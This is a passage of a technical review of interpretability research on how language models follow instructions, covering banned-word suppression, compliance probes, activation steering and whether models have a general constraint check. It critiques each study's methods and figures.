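Rana used patching to test whether these late activations matter, using 250 prompts, half of which the model had failed. One layer at a time, Rana replaced the vector at the last position before the answer with the vector from the same prompt without the ban.

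| Change in the word's probability | Layers 0–17 | Layers 20–23 | Layers 24–25 | Layers 26–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | less than 0.01 | +0.01 to +0.06 | +0.02 to +0.07 | +0.24 to +0.38 |
| Failures | less than 0.01 | −0.05 to −0.14 | −0.14 to −0.15 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

The value of +0.38 after layer 27 is little evidence about the mechanism, because no layers remain and the replacement just gives the output of the prompt without the ban. The values for layers 24 and 25 are more informative. Replacing the vector after layer 25 removes every trace of the ban from it and leaves only two layers to run, yet the word's probability is at most 0.07 higher than in the normal banned run. The last two layers must therefore be able to do most of the suppression by reading the instruction from earlier positions. This is good evidence that suppression happens late when it succeeds.

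In the failures sampled for patching, removing the ban's effect makes the word less likely, so the ban had made it more likely. However, the sample takes prompts equally from all five ranges of P₀, while about 70% of all failures have a P₀ of at least 0.8. The sample therefore overrepresents failures at low P₀, where the ban usually raises the word's probability. In the typical failure at high P₀, the ban lowers the word's probability, but not by enough.

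### Attention to the banned word

The first version attributed 87.5% of failures to *priming*, where naming the word activates it. The evidence was that the model attended more to the banned word in the instruction than to the words "do not", but Rana had not checked how often the same pattern appears when the model complies.

In the revised data, the model attends to the banned word in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes. The failure rate is about 25% across all prompts and about 24% among prompts with this attention pattern, so the pattern is almost useless for predicting failure. This makes sense, since a model needs to read the banned word to know what to avoid. A head can then use what it reads to raise or lower the word's score.

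Comparing the word's probability with and without the ban is more useful. The ban raised the probability in 27.2% of failures and 12.8% of successes. The model failed on about 41% of the prompts where the probability rose, compared with 22% of the rest. Rana now uses "priming" only for failures where the probability rose. In another 39.9% of failures, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1 but the model still preferred the word. In the remaining 32.9%, the ban had little effect.

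Even this result partly reflects the definition of failure. If a word with a P₀ of 0.05 becomes the model's preferred answer under the ban, its probability has almost certainly risen. Rana suggests replacing "do not say Paris" with a ban on naming any city, or with a description of the word. This might help in some cases, but the paper didn't test it, and naming the word raised its probability in only about 16% of all prompts.

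All of this evidence comes from one author and one fairly small model. The task is also unusually strict, because a model that may write only one word has to replace the natural answer immediately, whereas a model describing the sea can avoid a forbidden word by choosing a different sentence.

### Bans in longer texts

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested nine open models with up to about 20 billion parameters. They banned a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and then measured the word's probability. The word was generally more likely soon after the ban than after a long stretch of text, especially when that text was about the same topic. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest recent model, the effect was minimal or reversed.

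Mann and colleagues call this ironic rebound, but their comparison prompts omit the whole instruction, including the banned word. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of mentioning it. A prompt that mentions the word without banning it would be a better comparison.

They also disabled attention heads one at a time. Heads in early layers tended to suppress the word, while the strongest amplifiers were in layers 12 to 17. Typically, 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. This finding and Rana's account, in which the contest takes place in the last layers, could both be right because the methods measure different things. Disabling a head removes both its direct contribution to the output and its influence on later components, while Rana's scores count only direct contributions. A head in the middle of the network could therefore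 amplify the word by changing what a late feed-forward layer does. The studies also used different models and tasks, so they neither confirm nor refute each other.

The party game Taboo better shows how bans work when a model has room to write around them. The player must describe a target word without using five closely related words on the card. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested two open models on 194 Italian cards. They compared a ban in the prompt with two imposed from outside. One blocks forbidden tokens, either in advance or when the model completes a forbidden word. The other steers the model away from features for the forbidden words, without mentioning those words in the prompt.

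| Method | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Ban in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Tokens blocked in advance | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Words blocked as they appear | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Steering away from features | 55.7% | not tested | not tested |

Naming five forbidden words in the prompt raised Gemma's success rate from 34.0% to 91.2%. The success rate is the percentage of descriptions that followed the rules, including the rule against using the target word itself. Breaking that rule caused nearly all the failures under blocking. The improvement would be hard to explain if naming a word usually backfired.

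Written-out reasoning also seems to help GPT-OSS-20B, perhaps because the model can list the forbidden words and check a draft against them. But only the reasoning condition used a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Those tokens may include the forbidden words, so some of the gain could come from the penalty.

Steering was much less effective than banning the word in the prompt, and the 55.7% figure may overstate its success. In the sample that human players read, about 45% of the steered descriptions switched partly or wholly into another language, usually English, French or Spanish. A description in English is unlikely to contain a forbidden Italian word, even if the model has done nothing to avoid the concept. Still, the result shows that finding a feature that responds to a word is not enough to stop the model from writing it.

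Human players guessed the target from 31% of the steered descriptions and 23% of those written under a ban in the prompt. Candussio and colleagues suggest that steering leaves useful associations intact while stopping some of the forbidden words. However, the steered descriptions contained more forbidden words, which are strong clues. The study doesn't measure whether the forbidden concepts stay active inside the model when it follows the rules.

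### Does the concept remain when the model complies?

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for banned concepts in the activations of models that had avoided mentioning them. Their prompts start with a request such as "Describe an arctic environment." Some end there. Others add an instruction to include a white bear, or to avoid mentioning a white bear, a "large white mammal living in arctic regions", or something unrelated, such as flowers. They trained linear probes for 17 concept categories at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

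At the tokens associated with the concept, the probes detected a banned concept almost as strongly as a requested one. After layer 12, the average probe score was 0.83 for banned concepts, 0.90 for requested ones and 0.14 when the prompt didn't mention the concept. These scores prove little, because banned and requested concepts both scored 0.80 before the first layer, where the activations are just the token vectors of the prompt. The network hasn't computed anything at that point, so a probe that finds "white bear" is detecting the words in the prompt.

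Activations at the last token are a better test of whether the concept spreads beyond the words that name it. The difference was largest after layer 3, where the banned concept scored 0.67 and the unmentioned one 0.39, and it shrank in deeper layers. But prompts that asked for the concept scored only 0.37, so the probe can't be measuring only how active the concept is, and may respond partly to the form of the instruction.

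In all three models tested, bans that described the concept without naming it gave scores between those for requesting the concept and leaving it out. In Llama, the averages were 0.77 for a requested concept, 0.55 for one banned by description and 0.14 for one left out of the prompt. Ramnauth and Scassellati reasonably argue that repeated words alone can't explain these results. However, the description is still in the prompt, and a model that understands it should represent the concept. Requested concepts also scored higher than banned ones, which is evidence against a strong white bear effect, in which banning a concept would make it more active than requesting it.

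The study then tested whether the banned concept influences the text. Descriptions written under a direct ban scored an average of 0.012 higher on similarity to the concept than descriptions written without any ban. The difference was statistically reliable but about a tenth of the effect of asking for the concept. Descriptions written under an unrelated ban, such as the one on flowers, scored even higher than those under the direct ban. Some of these mentioned the concept outright, which inflates their scores, but so did some of the descriptions written without a ban. The small shift may therefore come from having any ban in the prompt.

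The researchers excluded responses that mentioned a banned concept, so the reported rate of zero explicit mentions under a direct ban doesn't show perfect compliance. In that condition, 33 of the 408 responses are missing from the analysis. If all 33 were violations, the real rate would be 8%, compared with 10% when nothing was banned.

### Telling a model not to think of something

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments, which Anthropic first published in 2025, in which researchers asked a Claude model to copy out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". They recorded the model's activations on the tokens of the copied sentence and measured how closely these matched a vector for that word.

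Every Claude model tested represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Even when told not to, most models represented it more strongly than unrelated words, which served as the baseline. The difference between the two instructions usually emerged in the second half of the network and shrank towards the end. In newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1, the representation returned to the baseline by the final layer, so it had practically no effect on the output. In the Claude 3 models, it was still above the baseline at that layer.

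The difference was much weaker or absent when the prompt contained a remark such as "I don't often think about aquariums", but about the same when the prompt promised a reward for thinking about the word. So the models' response depends on what the prompt asks or encourages them to do, not only on whether a negative word appears next to "aquariums".

In the "don't think" case, the prompt contains "aquariums" but none of the comparison words, and the mention alone might explain why "aquariums" remains slightly more active than those words. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, repeated the test in 25 open-weight models, using a baseline without the "don't think" instruction. When told not to think about the concept, most models reduced its activity to the baseline level, although some kept a weak trace.

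### Monitoring or leftover activation

Ramnauth and Scassellati propose that a model may keep the banned concept active to check each possible next word against it. If this *monitoring* explanation is right, the representation helps the model comply. Alternatively, the activity may be left over from processing the prompt, and the model complies by some other means or even despite that activity.

Leftover activation explains the existing measurements at least as well as monitoring does. The clearest signals in the white bear study appear at the tokens that name the concept, before the network has processed them. In the copying task, monitoring for "aquariums" would serve no purpose, because the sentence is fixed and doesn't contain the word, yet a faint trace of the concept remains in most of the Claude models. The open models where the trace disappears can evidently read the word and follow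 an instruction about it without keeping the concept active throughout the answer.

None of this rules out monitoring for the banned word when it is a likely next token. Rana's patching results suggest that such monitoring need not be constantly active. The word's identity can stay at the instruction tokens, and late attention heads can read it from there when the model is about to choose an answer. On this account, a model must represent a word to avoid it, but only in the sense that the information has to be available when needed.

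Researchers have also trained probes to predict whether a model will leave out a banned term, but a probe isn't enough to establish whether the model uses its representation of the term as a monitor or the representation is left over. Removing the representation while the model is complying could distinguish the two. Violations should increase if it serves as a monitor, and stay the same or decrease if it is left over. The removal would have to be precise, because the model may use the same late activations to represent the word and to write it, and removing those would keep "Paris" out of the answer in either case. A cleaner test would leave the answer position alone and change only what the late attention heads read from the instruction, for example by replacing "Paris" there with another city and checking which city the model then avoids.

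## Internal signals of whether an instruction will be followed

Short programs can check whether an answer follows many kinds of instruction, such as to avoid or include a particular word, use at most three sentences or return valid JSON (a data format made of brackets, names and values). Researchers can therefore sort large numbers of answers into successes and failures, then look for differences in the activations that came before them. If the same activations predicted compliance with many kinds of instruction, and changing them made a model comply more often, this would be evidence for a general constraint check.

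### Predicting compliance before the answer begins

*Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2025) examined the chat versions of four small models for an internal signal of whether they would follow an instruction. The prompts combined 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé or a joke about programmers, with five types of instruction. The model had to include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, use a word a minimum number of times, add placeholders in square brackets or end with an exact phrase.

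The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained a linear probe to predict whether the answer would comply with the instruction. They tested the probe on new tasks with familiar types of instruction and, separately, on a type of instruction missing from its training data.

| Model | AUC on new tasks | AUC on a new instruction type | AUC from knowing only the type |
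|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

Heo and colleagues' probe for whether a model will follow an instruction worked on new tasks but was close to chance on new types of instruction. They call the direction it found the *instruction-following dimension* and conclude that models may not have one that applies to all types of instruction. A later comparison across nine tasks also challenges the idea of a general signal.

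Training on more instruction types did not help. With 23 types in eight categories, the average AUC on a category missing from the training data was between 0.44 and 0.57. AUCs for individual categories ranged from 0.12 to 0.94, but each type had only 20 tasks. The 0.94 was for Mistral on punctuation, where it followed the instruction in about 6% of prompts, so the score depends on roughly one success.

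The last column of the table, calculated from the study's published success rates, casts doubt on the first column. Some types of instruction were much harder than others. For example, Llama 2 7B included required keywords 79% of the time but avoided forbidden ones only 19% of the time. A predictor that recognised only the type of instruction, and gave each prompt the average success rate for its type as a score, would do slightly better than the probe over the five types in every model.

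The researchers' description suggests that they pooled the instruction types when they trained and tested the probe. If so, the probe may have recognised little more than the type of instruction. This would also explain why it failed on new types, because such a probe can't distinguish between two prompts of the same type. Testing it on new tasks within each type separately would show whether it relied on instruction type.

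The probe also did badly in the middle of the answer, with an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.58, but recovered by the end. Heo and colleagues suggest that activations in the middle mostly concern the next token. If a model continuously monitored its own compliance, the signal should be clearer halfway through the answer than before the first word.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a later paper on a related question, uses a better control. It tests whether activations predict a correct answer in models that apply the same layers several times, and compares a probe on those activations with surface features of the text. After 48 tokens of reasoning, in cases where the model had not yet stated an answer, the probe reached an AUC of 0.758 and the surface features reached 0.515. The activations therefore contained information that those features missed, though a language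 model finetuned to read the text also predicted correctness better than the surface features did.

Probes for length instructions need a similar control. *LARFT* (2026) uses one probe at the first generated token to test whether the model has planned the length of its answer, and another at the last token to test whether it has kept count. The running count can be decoded from the second layer onwards, about as early as the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A correlation between the first-token probe's prediction and the final length is harder to interpret. If some prompts ask for 50 words and others for 500, the probe can predict much of the difference in length from the requested word count alone.

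### What the direction tracks and what it changes

To find out what their direction represents, Heo and colleagues took 20 prompts that forbade certain keywords and changed one property at a time, making the task more familiar, making the instruction easier, or rewording the prompt while keeping its meaning. They measured how closely the resulting change in activations aligned with the direction in the two Llama 2 models. The change from rewording aligned most closely, so they conclude that the direction is related more to phrasing than to difficulty.

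This sensitivity to wording could help explain why rewording a prompt sometimes makes a model comply. But the test covers few prompts and only one type of instruction, and it doesn't show that the rewordings changed compliance. A direction that encodes the type of instruction would also be sensitive to wording, since different types use different words.

The researchers then steered along this direction in the last layer, choosing the strength separately for each model and type of instruction. Compliance rose by 2 to 6 percentage points, for example from 58% to 64% in Mistral, while steering along random directions lowered it by 2 to 8 points. GPT-4's ratings of the answers did not fall. In the two models where the researchers tried steering in the opposite direction, compliance fell only slightly more than it did with random directions.

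The direction therefore has some effect, but the experiment can't show that it controls an internal check. The vector is added at the last layer, so no later layer can use it in further computation. It directly changes only the scores for possible next tokens, and can influence the rest of the answer only through the tokens the model then writes.

### Attention to the words of the constraint

An earlier paper, *Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023), tried to predict factual errors from attention. It treated factual questions as sets of constraints. A request for a film by a certain director that won a certain award, for example, has two constraints. The paper measured how strongly Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters attended to the words that name each constraint, such as the director's name, just before answering. Across more than 40,000 prompts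 from ten datasets, weaker attention to these words tended to precede wrong answers.

Their *SAT Probe* turns this into a prediction:

P(constraint k is satisfied) = σ(w · Aₖ + b)

Here Aₖ lists the attention weights on constraint k from every head in every layer, w and b are learned, and σ converts the result into a probability. The method multiplies the probabilities for questions with several constraints. If the two film constraints have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the answer has a 54% chance of being right.

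The probe predicted errors about as well as the model's own confidence in its answer, and combining the two usually worked best. Unlike overall confidence, the probe can indicate which constraint the answer breaks. A single probe trained on several kinds of constraint was competitive with separate probes for each kind. However, the team tested it on kinds it had been trained on, which is easier than Heo and colleagues' test of transfer to a new kind.

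Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not intervene on attention, so weak attention may be a symptom of the error rather than its cause. The attention weights also predicted how well known a basketball player was, with a correlation of at least 0.65, so they may mainly reflect whether the model has any facts to retrieve about a name. Ferrando and colleagues' experiments support this reading, because strengthening Gemma's unknown-name feature reduced attention even to famous names.

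The relationship is less consistent for instructions. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) finds that when written-out reasoning makes a model worse at following instructions, the model generally attends less to the constraint words while answering.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, found the opposite pattern when models failed to solve the task itself. They took problems a model had solved and added constraints that its solution already met, such as requirements on length or method. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 then solved only 91.4% of them on average, and many models with 32 to 72 billion parameters solved between 65% and 82%. The models attended more to the constraints in failed attempts than in successful ones.

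That study counts a wrong answer to the problem as failure, whereas *When Thinking Fails* counts a broken instruction. A model could attend too little to the constraints to obey them, or too much to solve the problem. For banned words, attention barely differed between successes and failures in Rana's results, so it can't serve as a general measure of compliance.

### Subtracting a prompt without the instruction

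Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, did not look for one direction for compliance. They computed a separate vector for each instruction from pairs of prompts. One prompt in a pair might ask for facts about Lionel Messi, and the other might make the same request but ask for valid JSON. If xᵢ and xᵢ⁺ are the activations at the last token of the prompt without and with the instruction, the steering direction u is the average difference, scaled to length 1:

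v = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ)

u = v / ‖v‖

With only two numbers per activation and two pairs of prompts, the subtraction might look like this:

| Request | Without the JSON instruction | With it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about Messi | (2, 1) | (4, 5) | (2, 4) |
| A description of the sea | (1, 0) | (5, 4) | (4, 4) |

The average difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). Averaging cancels most of what is specific to Messi or the sea and leaves whatever the instruction tends to change. This may include the topic of JSON, a tendency to begin with a bracket, and anything that helps the model check its output.

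For format instructions, the researchers chose the steering strength so that the activation's component along u matched its average over prompts with the instruction. In the example, that average is 6.3. A new request with activation (1, 2) has a component of 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2, so they would add 4.1u and get about (3.5, 5.3). They steered in one layer at every token.

The models tested were Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2. When the prompt didn't mention a format, the models produced the required one by accident about 10% of the time, and steering raised this to about 30%. When the prompt did state the format, the models complied between 60% and 90% of the time without steering, and steering noticeably improved compliance in two of the four. Some steered answers contained nonsense or repeated text.

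For length, Stolfo and colleagues derived a vector from general requests to be brief. Adding it at a strength of 20 shortened one film plot by Phi-3 from 15 sentences to 3, and a strength of 40 shortened it to one. At a strength of 20, the vector also made the model more likely to obey limits of one to five sentences when the prompt stated them.

For instructions to include a word, the team needed a separate vector for each word, which they computed from only 20 examples. Adding the vector made the model use the word more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The team also steered Phi-3 towards two constraints at once by adding each vector in its own layer. Compliance with both constraints improved when they combined format with length, and when they combined lowercase text with an excluded word.

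Format vectors from the instruction-tuned Gemma models also worked in their base models. In the 2-billion-parameter base model, they worked better than the model's own vectors. The base model must already be able to turn these activations into the right format. Instruction tuning may therefore mainly improve the model's ability to produce these activations from a written request. Similarly, chat training seems to connect existing features for unfamiliar names to declining to answer.

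### Sparse features, neurons and experts

A vector computed by subtraction can combine many features. *SAIF* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to separate these features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. It studied instructions to translate, summarise or include a keyword, each phrased in six ways across several languages. A vector derived from only one phrasing barely worked for other phrasings. The team scored each feature by the share of samples in which adding the instruction activated it, then steered the models with the highest-scoring features.

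For translation into French, steering with only the top feature never worked, even though that feature was clearly related to translation. Results peaked with 15 features, when about a quarter of the outputs fully followed the instruction, and declined with more. The peak was about 70% on a looser measure, which also counts outputs that mention the instruction without carrying it out. One output that was supposed to include the word "Sunday" read "To Include Sunday in text, please provide more information."

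Steering worked best in the last layer, where features respond to words such as "French" and "Paris". Steering one layer earlier lowered the looser score from 64% to 33%, and steering in layers before that mostly produced repetitive or irrelevant text. A vector added after the last layer can only raise or lower the scores of particular tokens, as in Heo and colleagues' experiment. The features identified by He and colleagues help produce the requested content, but this intervention can't reveal a mechanism that compares the output with the instruction.

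Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, studied individual neurons in Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen models using 1,200 instructions from six categories, including code, maths and summarising. For each instruction, they selected the neurons that were active most often. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons across both. The sets generally overlapped more for instructions in the same category than for instructions in different categories.

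The Qwen model is a mixture of experts: each feed-forward layer contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Prompts in the same category also tended to activate the same experts. The same prompt activated nearly the same experts before and after finetuning, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.94, while the sets of frequently active neurons changed more.

These categories are kinds of task, not restrictions on the output. A request for code also differs from a maths problem in vocabulary and subject, and either difference could activate different neurons. Zhang and colleagues argue that the neurons are critical to carrying out instructions, but overlap alone can't show what the model would fail to do without them.

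### Writing JSON or checking for JSON

A vector can raise compliance with a JSON instruction in at least two ways. It may encode "write JSON", which makes brackets and quotation marks more likely. Or it may strengthen a check that compares the text so far with the required format and corrects mistakes. Counting valid JSON answers can't distinguish the two.

Several of Stolfo and colleagues' results suggest that the vectors encode content associated with the instruction. When they converted the vectors into token scores, the JSON vector promoted brackets and the word "json", the German vector promoted common German words, and the Urdu vector promoted "Pakistan" and "Islam". A vector that only tracked whether the answer was in Urdu would not be expected to promote the name of a country.

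For forbidden words, the researchers first subtracted prompts in the usual way, using instructions not to use a word. The resulting vector promoted the forbidden word, so adding it would have made violations more likely. The vector evidently captured which word the instruction was about better than the fact that the word was forbidden. They got the desired effect only by computing a vector for including the word and subtracting it.

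The instruction to end with an exact phrase failed for a related reason. Each prompt required a different phrase, and averaging probably removed the phrases from the vector. If the average had kept a general mechanism for checking the ending, it might still have helped the model use the phrase in its prompt. The length vector didn't contain a particular limit either, but making answers shorter is enough to satisfy more limits such as "at most three sentences". Stolfo and colleagues also report positive results for exact lengths, which are harder to explain by shorter answers alone unless the original answers were usually too long.

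None of this rules out a check, since a content vector could also be the input to one. *PRISM* (2026) sets the task of recovering a model's instructions using only activations from the tokens it generates. Success would show that the model still encodes the instructions while it answers, but not that it uses them.

An instruction to use a word exactly once would better distinguish the two explanations. After the model has written the word, a content vector should keep raising the probability that the model writes it again, while a check should start lowering that probability. Researchers could compare the same continuation with and without an earlier use of the word, then patch the activations that differ to see whether they control the change in probability.

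## One general constraint check or many separate skills

Heo and colleagues' probe for compliance failed on new types of instruction. This suggests that models have no general constraint check, but one failed probe is weak evidence. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, ran a broader set of tests on nine tasks in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Two tasks require a certain number of characters or words, one requires JSON, and two require the model to include or leave out a given term. The other four specify topic, sentiment, register (formal or informal) or whether the text should be toxic.

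For each of the nine tasks, researchers trained a specialist probe to predict from the activations whether a response satisfied the instruction. If one component checked compliance on all nine, its output might lie along a single direction, and a general probe trained on all the tasks should do about as well as the specialists. The general probe did consistently worse, with an accuracy of 0.72 in Llama, 0.68 in Gemma and 0.63 in Qwen, where guessing would give 0.5. Specialists also did poorly on each other's tasks, except where the tasks call for similar skills.

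Another test removed one task's information from the activations for a second task. The researchers trained a linear probe, deleted the direction it used, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. They then deleted all of these directions from the second task's activations and measured how much accuracy its probe lost:

normalised drop = (A − A′) / (A − chance)

Here A is the accuracy before the removal and A′ is the accuracy after. If accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and chance is 0.5, the drop is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, so the probe has lost half its advantage over guessing. A general check should produce large drops between most pairs of tasks. Rocchetti and Ferrara found only a few dependencies, and these were asymmetric. Removing one task's information could harm a second task much more than removing the second task's information harmed the first.

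Some researchers conclude that models follow instructions by coordinating many linguistic skills rather than by running one abstract check. Their evidence counts against a single linear signal that a constraint is satisfied, but it is less informative about whether different constraints rely on shared components.

### How a shared part could escape a linear probe

Suppose a model has one detector for whether the term named in the instruction has appeared in the text, and uses it for both inclusion and exclusion constraints.

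| Instruction | Has "dog" appeared? | Detector | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include "dog" | yes | 1 | yes |
| Include "dog" | no | 0 | no |
| Leave out "dog" | yes | 1 | no |
| Leave out "dog" | no | 0 | yes |

A specialist for either task can read the detector. But the inclusion specialist gets every exclusion case wrong, because the same reading means the opposite in the exclusion task. A general linear probe gets at most three of the four rows right, even if it can also read which instruction applies, because no straight boundary separates the first and last rows from the middle two. Two of the tests would therefore show nothing in common between the tasks, although both depend on the same component.

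The removal test would detect this case, because deleting the detector ruins both specialists. It could miss a component that writes its output in a different direction for each task, but a general probe with enough examples might learn all the directions. The tests therefore partly cover each other's gaps, but even together they can't rule out a shared component whose output takes a complicated form. The removal test also isn't a causal test of compliance, because it measures what a probe can read rather than what the model writes.

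The tasks also use different kinds of text: news articles for topic, film and product reviews for sentiment, and online comments for toxicity. A probe trained on one task may therefore fail on another only because the text is different. The groupings of tasks also varied between models. In Gemma, leaving out a term was represented most like including a term, topic and toxicity. In Llama, it was grouped with toxicity, sentiment and word count. Rocchetti and Ferrara attribute this to differences between the models, which is possible, but noisy measurements would also produce unstable groupings.

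Probes for length and format succeeded in earlier layers than probes for meaning. This may reflect when the relevant property of the text becomes available, rather than when the model checks it against an instruction. For example, an instruction to include a term requires repeating a word from the prompt, and a model can detect repeated words whether or not anyone has asked for them. The same study found that the Qwen probes relied heavily on general language features, while the Llama probes picked up signals more specific to the constraints.

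### Why the probes could not have found a plan

Rocchetti and Ferrara also trained probes at different points in the prompt and response. Accuracy was close to chance while the model processed the prompt, rose sharply at the start of the response, stayed steady, and peaked at the end. They interpret this as evidence that the model monitors constraints as it generates and does not plan beforehand.

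The procedure described in the appendix cannot support this conclusion. The researchers collected a fixed set of texts from four language models and several existing collections, then ran each prompt and response through the models under study in a single pass. They therefore recorded activations while the models processed existing responses, not while they generated their own. For incorrect examples, the researchers used a correct response to a different version of the task. For instance, a prompt that asks for five words might appear once with a five-word sentence, labelled correct, and once with a twenty-word sentence, labelled incorrect.

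The response can't affect activations at earlier positions, so the activations at the end of the prompt are the same whichever label the response has. As long as both labels are equally common for each prompt, no probe at that point can do better than chance, even if the model has planned its own answer in detail. Accuracy can rise only after the response begins, when the input first contains something that distinguishes the labels. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the rhyme experiments, where some models had information about the rhyme before the line began.

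The supplied texts are less of a problem for the main question, because a general check ought to recognise a violation in someone else's text as well as in the model's own. But swapping responses doesn't suit every task. The JSON prompts differ only in what the JSON should describe, such as an animal or a vehicle. A swapped response would be valid JSON about the wrong thing, and a probe trained on such pairs would learn to match subjects rather than check the format. A sentence written to avoid "cat" will usually avoid "dog" too, so it may not violate the instruction it is paired with. The appendix lists a program for checking each of these tasks but doesn't explain how the programs relate to the swapping.

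### Instructions that select a circuit

How a model uses an instruction may also be harder to see than where the model stores it. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied this in OLMo 2, an open model family with published versions from before and after instruction training. Each prompt combined an instruction with a query. For example, the same adjective might follow "Given an adjective, state its antonym" or an instruction to give its comparative form.

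The researchers took the activation at the last token of the instruction, usually a full stop, and copied it into a run where a meaningless filler token replaced the instruction. If the model moved towards the right answer, that one position must have carried information about the instruction. They measured the change with the reciprocal rank of the right answer, which is 1 if it is the model's top prediction, 1/2 if it is second, and so on.

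Copying the activation at two layers together often helped more than the separate effects would suggest:

effect(layers i and j) ≥ effect(layer i) + effect(layer j)

In one small model, layers 3 and 7 together had a strong effect on whether the model could tell if an animal can fly, but each had a much weaker effect alone. In an invented example, the answer might start in 100th place, with a reciprocal rank of 0.01. Copying either layer alone moves it to 20th place, a gain of 0.04. Copying both moves it to second place, a gain of 0.49, which is much more than the 0.08 expected from adding the two separate gains.

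Reciprocal rank exaggerates such jumps because moving from second place to first raises the score far more than moving from 100th to 20th. Two effects that simply add up inside the network could therefore look like an interaction on this measure. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues saw the same pattern in the answer's raw score, so the measure is unlikely to explain all of it.

Restoring one layer has little effect here because the model needs both, whereas in the toy model either copy, h₂ or h₃, was sufficient. A researcher who patches one layer at a time could miss an important part of how a model processes instructions, or wrongly conclude that two instructions share no processing.

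A linear probe on these same representations identified the task more than 98% of the time across 200 versions of each instruction, even in models without instruction training. A linear probe can therefore read the instruction from the activations even though they don't act linearly.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced paths from each prompt token to the answer in models with 1 billion parameters. Mostly the same attention heads were active in the earliest layers for every instruction, but the active heads in later layers differed. They describe the instruction representations as *circuit selectors*, meaning that shared components encode the instruction and the resulting representation determines which circuit handles the query.

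If this is right, models could use shared parts to read instructions and separate parts to carry them out, so the answer need not be only one mechanism or only many. But the evidence that the reading parts are shared is weak. Early layers may look alike for almost any prompt, since much of their work is basic text processing. The tracing followed only the strongest attention links and involved no interventions. Most of the instructions also set a task, such as naming an animal's colour, rather than restricting how the model could write.

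One instruction included a restriction on the output: "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." More of the strong paths started at the first full stop, before the restriction, than at any other token the researchers examined. The pattern of active heads differed markedly at the second full stop. Perhaps the model handles the task and the output restriction separately, but one prompt isn't enough evidence to establish this.

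### A shared store for words and numbers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes another kind of shared part. In neuroscience, global workspace theory proposes that the brain's many specialised processes run mostly on their own but can all read from a small common store. Anthropic researchers looked for a similar arrangement in several Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

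They started by measuring how a small change in an activation h at one layer affects the model's final activations, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Combining J with the weights that turn final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Pushing an activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to output "spider", either immediately or later. Combinations of a few such directions form the *J-space*, which accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

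These directions work in many tasks. When the researchers replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China", Sonnet 4.5 answered questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. Across 192 such replacements with countries, months, animals and numbers, the model's top answer changed as predicted in 76 cases, or 101 when the replacement was twice as strong. Several separate circuits can therefore use a word in the J-space, though not reliably.

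The line-width task directly compares an inferred constraint with an explicit question. The researchers gave the model wrapped text and asked it either to continue the text, to state the number of characters in a line, or to give the first letter of that number. In one example, the model counted 46 characters. The researchers then replaced every number in the forties in the J-space with the corresponding number in the sixties.

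| Request | Is the count in the J-space? | Effect of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the wrapped text | no | The line breaks in the same place |
| State the count | yes | The answer changes from "46" to "65" |
| Give the first letter of the count | yes | The answer changes from "F" to "S" |

Results were similar across eleven passages. The model always needs the character count, but it uses the shared store (the J-space) only when asked about the count. This supports the view that line breaking is a dedicated skill. It also suggests that a stated limit, such as "keep every line under 60 characters", might involve the J-space, unlike wrapped text, though the experiments did not include one.

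Other constraints do seem to involve the J-space. In one couplet, Sonnet 4.5 planned to end its line on "fight". Replacing the planned word with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme influenced the word before it. In another test, the model needed a concept's J-space directions in earlier layers to avoid mentioning the concept, but needed only those in later layers to name it. This is some evidence that models use their representation of a banned idea to comply with the ban, but it comes from one example task, and removing the representation may just have left the model unable to tell what to avoid.

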